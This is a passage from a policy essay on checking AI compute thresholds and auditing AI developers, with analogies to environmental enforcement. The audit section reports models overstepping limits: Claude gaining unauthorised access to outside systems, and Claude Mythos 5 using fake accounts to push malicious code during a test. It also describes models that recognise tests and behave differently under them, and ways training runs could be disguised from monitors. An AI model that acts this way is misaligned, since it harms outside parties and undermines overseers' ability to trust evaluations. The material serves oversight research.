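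As with satellite alerts, the effect of even a small error rate depends on the base rate. If 100 of 10,000 chips were training models, the software would correctly flag 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others, so only a quarter of its alerts would be correct. If half the chips were training models, 97% of the alerts would be correct. A provider whose customers mostly do other work would get many more false alarms for each training job it found.

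A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the provider could reduce these errors by ignoring any signal that didn't persist across many chips for several days. This would remove random errors, but it would not help with legitimate work that always resembles training, just as a second satellite picture would not have helped the Wisconsin researchers with the hedge.

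Even a correct alert that chips are being used for training doesn't show a violation, because most training is legal. The readings are mainly useful for checking what a developer has declared. If the developer says a group of chips was used in March to answer users' questions but the readings suggest training, the auditor has a reason to ask about the discrepancy.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work over five rounds, improving the software after each one. The software was right about 95% of the time on average against new kinds of disguise. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, the case most like a large run. It did worst when the person disguising the training could study the software, detecting between 43% and 87% of the new disguises.

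The researchers think detection has a lasting advantage because training a model takes more energy than running it. To run a finished model, a chip passes the data through it once. Training adds a second pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the first. Training therefore needs about three times the energy for the same amount of text. A developer can rearrange or reduce that work but can't eliminate it. Energy use alone is still ambiguous, because a chip that answers three times as many questions also uses about three times the energy.

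These results are promising, but the experiment was fairly small. The largest machines had eight chips, and all the jobs together took about 117 chip-hours, whereas a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million. The researchers also devised the disguises and the software meant to detect them, and someone with more money at stake might devise better disguises. They have published their code and invited others to try. A blind test like the ones for methane satellites, with outsiders choosing the jobs, would be more convincing.

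The biggest weakness is that the counters report through software that the machine's operator can alter. A cloud provider checking its customers doesn't have this problem, because a customer who rents a chip normally doesn't control the machine's underlying software. Providers could therefore start using the method fairly soon. A regulator checking a developer that owns its chips faces the same problem as China's environment ministry, which relied on chimney monitors that the power plants could influence.

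Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the regulator would need. The chip has to supply readings that its owner can't change, sign them so that nobody can substitute old or invented ones, and prove that the monitoring software is the approved version. Rahman and Tajdari assume that these protections work, so their experiment is not evidence that anyone can build them.

### Power meters and network taps

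A separate meter could check the counters, as the NASA satellite did for China's chimneys. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on a small scale by running 49 jobs on a desktop computer plugged into an ordinary smart plug and comparing the plug's readings with the chip's own. If someone else controlled the meter, an operator who forged the counters would have to make them match its readings.

Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the operations performed in a whole data centre from the energy that reaches it. A government could do this without the approval of the country it suspects, using data from espionage or from devices that measure activity on the electricity grid. The researchers compare this method to economists' use of electricity consumption to question China's official growth figures, and they expect it to detect only large violations.

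In the example run, an auditor who measured 97 gigawatt-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 10²⁶ operations. If the true utilisation was 30%, the real figure would be 7.5 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold. The auditor would also need to know which chips the site used and how much of the energy went into cooling. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's utilisation and power use as an unsolved research problem.

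Network taps are devices that copy the data passing between chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so the traffic contains a lot of information about the work, which an auditor could compare with the job the developer had declared. Developers would worry that the traffic could reveal their models, so Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the tap before anyone installs it, and that the tap send its data to a secure computer that releases only a limited result. Operators could add taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need new hardware beside the chips. Researchers still have to show that an auditor could use the traffic to rule out undeclared work.

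### Re-running part of a declared run

None of these measurements connects a training run to a particular model. To establish that link, a developer could save copies of the model at regular points during training and give them to the auditor along with the training data and code. The auditor would pick some of the intervals between copies, repeat the training for each on a trusted computer, and check that the result matched the next copy. Small differences are normal because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

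The auditor wouldn't need to repeat the whole run to catch a largely invented account, but catching a small omission could take a lot of compute. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and gives a false account of half of them. Checking ten at random would reveal at least one false interval 99.9% of the time. If only ten of the 1,000 were false, checking 50 would reveal one about 40% of the time. Those 50 checks would take 5% of the original compute, which for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP means using 5,000 chips for 29 days.

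The developer would have to hand over some of its most valuable secrets, so the check would need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak them. Several chipmakers have introduced or announced a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let an approved program analyse secret data and release only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried an early version with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, though for safety tests rather than for checking training runs. Researchers also need to learn how to spot data and code that a developer has designed to fool the re-run.

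Even a perfect match would prove only that the declared run produced the declared model. The developer might also have trained an undeclared model on the same chips. The auditor therefore has to compare the total declared work with all the work the chips did, which requires reliable counters or meters. Someone still has to look for undeclared chips.

Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest necessary part, because a cheater will choose the easiest way round it. If the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a false account of a declared run but only a 40% chance of finding an undeclared data centre, a cheater will build the data centre. They conclude that cheaters will probably still be able to evade technical checks until researchers solve many of these problems, but that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little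 preparation. A domestic regulator has an easier task than an auditor checking a foreign state, because it can demand records and punish people for false ones.

### Why a compute total can mislead

A developer can split a large training effort into smaller runs or spread it across several sites. This shouldn't change the legal position in California, where the law counts compute per model, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material changes by the developer. But it makes the total harder to check, because each cloud provider or meter records only part of the work. Rahman and Tajdari cite research arguing that authorities could still detect a run split between providers, as long as each provider can recognise training on its own chips.

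More efficient methods are a harder problem, because they let a developer build an equally capable model while honestly staying below the threshold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four, which is below even Europe's threshold. Better and cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold each year. The regulator could end up with a long list of unremarkable models while missing some capable ones.

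Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given level of ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems long enough for others to prepare defences, and they recommend reviewing thresholds regularly.

A model can also gain abilities after its initial training. Its developer might connect it to new tools or let it work on each problem for longer, which uses more compute without further training. A developer might also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, so the small model's total training compute shows little about where its abilities came from.

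### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this, because they need only an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, not a precise measure of danger. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, but it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Computing operations are also easier to define in law than dangerous abilities. Wasil and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but relatively straightforward for this reason.

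A threshold also spares most companies any work. California's legislature added the revenue test for the heavier duties to avoid burdening smaller firms behind the frontier. If a threshold includes a harmless model, the burden is moderate, since the developer has to test and report but can still release it. In this respect the thresholds are closer to Belgium's sulphur alerts, which lead to an inspection, than to Brazil's remote embargoes.

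This defence works better for harmless models above the threshold, because closer review can correct the mistake, than for dangerous models below it, which may get no review. The EU has partly addressed both errors. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it judges it comparably capable. Officials have no such discretion under California's definition. The state's law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below 10²⁶ operations, and the legislature acknowledged that such models might eventually need separate legislation.

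## Outside auditors working inside AI developers

A regulator can use a compute total to identify which models deserve a closer look, but someone still has to examine the model, the developer's records and its safeguards. Outside evaluators used to do this mostly by testing a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a developer's staff are using an unreleased model. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, another AI company, which happened well before the stage at which outsiders normally test a model. Apollo was preparing to offer closer evaluations itself, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the example supports it.

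In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Evaluators with this kind of access are called embedded assessors. Both companies have since admitted some by voluntary agreement.

Most of the findings so far come from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI's assessors were only starting work in late 2026.

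### Access and the right to publish

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

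A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
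- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed separately for each task |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't pre-approved |
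| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Money | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential or non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request delays, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

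OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

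According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce may similarly disclose which access requests OpenAI turned down. These rights make it harder for a company to present a restricted audit as complete, though they don't supply the missing evidence.

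Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this objection and adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports a month after Gyges wrote, which answers part of the criticism but doesn't give METR the authority of a bank examiner.

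### Agreement with the verdict, criticism of the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

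In October, METR published its assessment of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

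Why a factory or an AI model passes an audit matters as much as whether it passes. A factory that meets its pollution limit only because orders are down will exceed the limit when business recovers. Similarly, if a model is safe only because its capabilities are limited, that doesn't show its successor will be safe.

METR did this fairly light review before it had its new access. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's private version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The private version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers now know that the public report is too favourable on this point, but they can't judge by how much.

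In May, METR (2026) reached a similarly split verdict on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a small mistake that a reader who saw only the summary could not have found.

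The public and private versions differed more clearly on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

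Preparing records for an auditor can also reveal problems before the auditor reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

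### When a model suspects a test

Much of the evidence in these reports comes from behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model a chance to misbehave and record what it does. Like Volkswagen's cars, an AI model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an unrealistic email or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat, but it can do so without being programmed to look for them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, noting that its models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

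The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This doesn't show that the model's suspicion made it behave better, or that it would behave badly in ordinary use. To learn that, evaluators would need to know how often it has the same suspicion during real work. If it nearly always does, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but if it rarely does, the tests have mostly measured how it acts under unusual conditions.

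The figure does show how little such tests can reveal about an unsuspecting model. If an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves, the evaluator can normally be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only 40 show how it behaves when unsuspecting, and 40 clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as 7%. The model may have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs too, because evaluators usually look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, which may not mention it.

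A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it impossible to tell whether the model has improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, took actions outside an AISI hacking exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Either better training or greater awareness of being tested would produce the same improvement in behaviour.

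A model that believes it is in a test does not always behave better, either. It may attack real targets because it thinks they are simulated. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the company's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

Records of ordinary work avoid some of the problems with artificial tests, much as road tests avoided some of the problems with laboratory tests in the Volkswagen case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's plan to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their controls during internal use. Only the developer has those records, so an assessor without good access must rely more on artificial tests, which are becoming less informative.

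### Stronger audits and the case for limits

Miles Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their audits justify. Brundage heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for independent audits of AI developers. He and his colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. They suggest the lowest level as a starting point for the industry and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under such a scheme, METR's October review and a year of embedded work could both count as audits, with their assurance levels distinguishing them.

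Evaluators have begun to standardise their working conditions too. Transluce will describe the terms of its OpenAI pilot using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit AI developers in the usual sense. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks companies should publish their evidence so that many researchers can argue over it. METR's experience supports her. METR and Anthropic researchers looked at the same confidential data on research speed and both remained very uncertain about what it meant, and more outside readers might have helped.

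Developers reply that some of this evidence would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic says that safety information can help malicious actors and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, which was much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

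The argument has some force, because a safety audit that helped rivals build powerful models faster would partly defeat its purpose. But a company interested only in its profits would make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell which motive lies behind a redaction. The argument also doesn't explain why nobody else may read the full version in confidence. A committee of British MPs asked for the full version, but White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce give its unredacted findings to a safety committee, but that committee is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

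Security concerns justify restricting who gets access more than they justify restricting what assessors may conclude. Each additional person with access to unreleased models increases the risk of theft, so it is reasonable for OpenAI to vet assessors and require them to work on its devices. Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. Apollo's whole project amounts to two years of one person's work, although it will also take up OpenAI researchers' time. A shortage of qualified evaluators may limit these audits more than cost does, since METR is now working inside both companies.

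### What the EU can demand

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. In the EU, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can compel cooperation. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission:

- demand technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it is investigating a systemic risk;
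- require access to the model for that purpose, including its source code;
- order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

A developer that refuses, or supplies false information, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so it could read material that a company won't publish. That would address the main objection to releasing evidence like METR's.

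The Act's provisions on models don't mention stationing inspectors in a developer's offices or interviewing its staff, so METR's voluntary access goes further in those respects. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. A developer could argue that a model used only by its own employees isn't covered, but Anthropic's risk report treats internal use as the more likely source of a catastrophe.

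## Which environmental findings carry over to AI, and which do not

Several papers have borrowed from environmental enforcement to design oversight of AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the Gujarat experiment as evidence about who should choose and pay AI auditors. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares Volkswagen's diesel cars with AI models that behave better under test. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for AI computing, modelled on pollution permits. But no regulator appears to have used remote evidence to penalise an AI developer for breaking an AI rule, so any claim that an environmental finding carries over is an inference. The inference is reasonable if the condition that produced the finding also holds for AI developers.

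### What a first alert can justify

Ibama can act on satellite alerts partly because most clearing in the Amazon is illegal, whereas undeclared data centres are probably rare. Two hypothetical cases show how much this difference matters. In both, the system detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites.

| | Forest clearings | Computing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number monitored | 1,000 | 2,000 |
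| Violations | 900 illegal clearings | 10 undeclared sites |
| Correct alerts | 810 | 9 |
| False positives | 5 | about 99 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 99% | 8% |

So 810 of the 815 forest alerts are right, but only about 9 of the 108 computing alerts are. The figure of 2,000 sites is plausible because *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and there are many more below that size. The figure of ten undeclared sites is a guess, and if there were 100, about half the computing alerts would be right.

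The 5% false-positive rate for forest depends on officials being able to find nearly all the clearing permits. A search for undeclared data centres would likewise need a nearly complete register of the declared ones.

Violations are common in many areas of environmental law. Cynthia Giles, a former senior US enforcement official, believes non-compliance is rampant, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Next Generation of Regulatory Compliance* (2023). Ho and Honigsberg, in *Constructing Environmental Compliance*, contrast her view with the textbook assumption that most firms comply. But violation rates vary between rules. For example, few ships off Belgium now break the sulphur limit.

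An alert about a computing site should work the same way. It could justify a letter asking the owner what the building is for, and a visit if the answer is unconvincing. If each alert led to a power cut, about 99 innocent owners would lose electricity along with the nine guilty ones. In the forest case, an alert could justify an immediate temporary embargo, as long as officials have looked for a permit and the owner can appeal quickly.

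More checks would allow stronger action. If investigators ran a second check with the same error rates on the 108 flagged sites, about 62% of the sites it flagged would be undeclared. A third check would raise the share to 97%. But each check misses a tenth of the real violations, so all three would flag only about seven of the ten undeclared sites.

The calculation also assumes that the checks fail for different reasons. Like an AI data centre, a cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of electricity around the clock and has to get rid of the heat. It could therefore mislead both a satellite analyst and an investigator reading electricity records, though an inspector who looked at the machines could tell the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, the largest using up to 500 megawatts.

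Investigators can also raise the base rate by choosing where to look. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that complaints about American nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. A tip from an employee or an unexplained purchase of chips could similarly narrow 2,000 sites to a few dozen.

### Which kinds of evasion to expect

Polluters have evaded monitoring in ways that depended on particular conditions, and AI developers meet most of them:

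| Environmental finding | Condition behind it | Does AI development meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some landowners probably cleared patches too small for the alerts | People know the limit and can divide the activity cheaply | Largely. Legal thresholds are public, and developers can spread training over more time or more sites |
| Air was cleaner on days when monitors ran | People know when the check will happen and can change their behaviour briefly | Yes, for tests before a release |
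| Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory tests but not road tests | The product can recognise a test | Yes, for some models |
| Power plants probably overstated their improvement | The firm gains from a low figure and controls the measurement | Yes, for a developer near a compute threshold |
| Auditors reported illegal pollution as legal | The firm chooses and pays the auditor | Partly. Developers choose their assessors but do not always pay them |

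Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what site size each kind of monitoring stops working. They cite a test in which software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A hundred of these chips fit in a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

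The problem will probably get worse even if nobody tries to evade the rules. A cattle rancher will need about as much pasture in ten years as today, but more efficient training will push AI regulators to lower their thresholds and look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as a result. They think monitoring the chips in known data centres will hold up better, because inspectors can check each chip wherever it is.

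**Predictable tests.** Ferrara uses the legal term "defeat device" for any AI system that meets three conditions: something in the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use, the system behaves differently in response without anyone disclosing it, and the difference improves its test result. A model that openly refuses a dangerous request doesn't qualify. Nobody has to intend the deception, because training can reward behaviour that looks good to evaluators. The evidence that this happens without prompting is disputed, because in a leading experiment the rate of such behaviour changed a lot when researchers reworded the instructions.

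A developer can also produce a misleading result without any such mechanism in the model. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking of chatbots, where it briefly came second, but released a different version to the public. The ranking's organisers said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and changed the rules.

Records of a model's everyday work are the closest equivalent to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, but this remedy carries over to AI less well than the problem does. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand what causes the damage. Nobody understands AI models well enough to make similar predictions, so good behaviour on a thousand ordinary tasks is weaker evidence about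 the next one. *Certified Safe* (2024) adds that this lack of understanding gives developers new ways to mislead a regulator.

*Certified Safe* also notes that solving the Volkswagen case took more than the road tests. Regulators learned about the software in August 2015 from an employee who defied supervisors' instructions. Employees of AI companies could do the same, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers.

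The usual way to check a self-report is to get a second measurement from someone with no interest in the result. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that people are far more likely to pay the tax they owe when banks and employers also report their income. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the example of American carmakers, which publish fuel-economy figures that the EPA can audit. For AI, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records of their customers' computing, much as banks and telephone companies keep records for the police. If a developer owns its data centres, a regulator would have to compare the developer's figures with those of its electricity or chip supplier.

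**Auditors.** The Gujarat result has a parallel in American emissions testing. Raji and colleagues report that car owners tend to stop using stations that fail their vehicles, and that stations that also sell other things pass more cars that should fail. An AI evaluator that takes no money may still depend on the developer for access to its models, and could lose future access if it writes a harsh report. Random assignment and surprise rechecks should therefore help even where nobody pays the auditor, though the Gujarat experiment did not test that case.

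### Alerts without anyone to act on them

Alerts achieved little when the recipient lacked the authority, staff or will to respond, as with most UN methane alerts and with Brazil's deforestation alerts under Bolsonaro. This finding probably carries over to AI almost unchanged, because it depends little on what the alert is about.

Researchers have studied how to detect violations of AI agreements much more than how to respond to them. Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect violations but leave responses to future work, apart from suggesting that small-scale chip smuggling warrants a milder response than an illegal training run. Koopmanschap and Barten also cover only detection. Experience with the methane programmes suggests deciding first who will receive an alert, what that person can demand, and how soon the developer must answer.

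AI regulators can easily identify and contact the largest developers, whereas a methane alert may go to a foreign ministry that has to find out who owns the well.

Staffing will be harder, and a regulator without enough experts may end up relying on the company's own. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

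### When to act before a hearing

The dispute over Brazil's embargoes suggests that the right order of penalty and hearing depends on how fast the harm is growing and how easily the authorities can undo a mistake:

| | Penalty is easy to undo | Penalty is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm grows slowly** | Warning first | Full hearing first |
| **Harm grows fast** | Penalty first, hearing within days | Brief halt to the dangerous activity only, hearing within days |

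Most breaches of current AI laws would probably call for a warning first. If a developer files a safety report late, the harm from waiting another two weeks is usually small. A developer should normally get a hearing before a ban on selling its model, because customers may move to a rival and stay there even if the ban is lifted.

Whether to pause an unauthorised training run is a closer call. A developer that saves copies of its model during training can resume from the latest one, so a pause destroys little work. But at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing a run with 100,000 chips for a week would waste about $34 million of computing, and the developer couldn't recover the lost time. A regulator should therefore have more than one satellite or power reading before ordering a pause.

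Publishing a model for anyone to download is the clearest case for acting first, because people can copy the files within hours and the developer can't recall them. If a regulator has good evidence that a developer has skipped a required safety test, holding the release for a few days does much less damage than letting it go ahead by mistake. An embargo on active forest clearing is justified for the same reason.

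In any of these cases, the developer needs to know what rule it has broken. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of the most advanced models on unspecified criteria. If so, those developers are worse off than Brazilian farmers, who at least know that a permit will clear them. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Regulators could adopt the same rule.

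### Who would object

Monitoring provoked opposition in Brazil and the Gulf of Mexico when it cost many people money, made mistakes anyone could understand, or lacked a clear basis in statute.

Rules for the largest AI developers would impose costs on only a few rich companies. Public protest on their behalf seems unlikely, but they have other ways to resist. In the Mississippi turbine case, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. If monitoring also covered universities, small cloud companies and cryptocurrency miners, it could provoke broad opposition, as Brazil's embargoes did. This is a reason to keep thresholds high, even though monitoring would then miss more activity.

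Outsiders would also find it harder to see mistakes in AI audits. A Brazilian farmer flagged for removing an old orchard can show a journalist the land, but a developer may not be able to prove its innocence without revealing trade secrets. This could reduce public anger at false alerts, but it would remove some of the pressure to correct them. Regulators would need to publish their error rates, which neither side in Brazil's dispute over farm credit has done.

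European and Californian regulators enforce duties named in statutes, and ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published blueprints for a federal law. Holding back releases on unstated criteria looks more vulnerable to legal challenge, because after the Gulf ruling a developer would have an obvious argument that Congress never authorised it.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Remote sensing carries over better for finding data centres than for checking how developers use them, because computing produces no emissions that reveal its purpose. Many environmental signals don't establish a violation either, but an inspector can follow them up by checking a fishing licence or taking a fuel sample. Nobody yet has an equally dependable test for what a data centre's chips have been doing.

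The Gujarat researchers compared hundreds of factories, and the fishing studies estimated how common untracked vessels were without identifying any of them. Neither method works with only five or ten large AI developers, but a regulator can monitor all of them continuously instead of inspecting a sample. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. Such a law would suit assessors working inside the companies better than it would suit satellite monitoring.

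Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the findings, a safeguard that environmental monitoring often has. Imazon could check the Brazilian government's deforestation figures because it could analyse satellite images itself. Outsiders can't repeat an audit of a developer's private records, but a second auditor with confidential access could, much as engineering colleges rechecked the factories in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, which could organise such rechecks.

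The most serious difference is that total compute is a poor measure of harm. A tonne of methane warms the climate by the same amount whoever releases it, but 10²⁶ operations may produce a harmless model or a dangerous one. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) makes this point ("Compute is not harm") while arguing for tradable computing permits. It proposes permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations and incident reports, and suggests auctioning the permits to pay for audits.

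The result from Surat does not carry over directly to AI. The market there cut particulate emissions, and people breathe fewer particulates if factories emit fewer. A market in computing permits might cut computing just as well without making any model safer. Developers would have a reason to get more capability from each operation, which could even make dangerous models cheaper to train. The argument for permits is stronger if the aim is to save energy, which is one of the goals of *AI Cap-and-Trade*.

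### Arms control and financial audit as alternatives

Arms control looks like a better model if the suspected violator is a government. Environmental agencies mostly deal with firms they can order to hand over records, but no agency can order a rival state to open a secret data centre. Missing one AI violation could also do far more harm than missing one illegal clearing. Arms-control treaties deal with both problems by giving inspectors agreed rights of access. Wasil and colleagues cite the New START nuclear treaty, which allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, and the chemical weapons treaty, which lets members request an inspection at short notice.

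AI chips also resemble nuclear material in that only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could therefore record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, as nuclear inspectors do with sealed containers but nobody can do with trees or fish. The method would work less well for chips already sold. Of about 20 million in existence, one count traced nearly 16 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

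These are good reasons to use arms control as the model for counting chips and for agreements between rival states, but weaker reasons to drop the environmental findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses satellite images to help plan its inspections, and Baker and colleagues recommend combining images with inspections of suspect data centres. Belgium uses aircraft readings of ships in much the same way, and its records show how often the inspection comes too late or never happens. Arms control also offers little guidance on a private developer's right to a hearing, which domestic regulators will have to respect.

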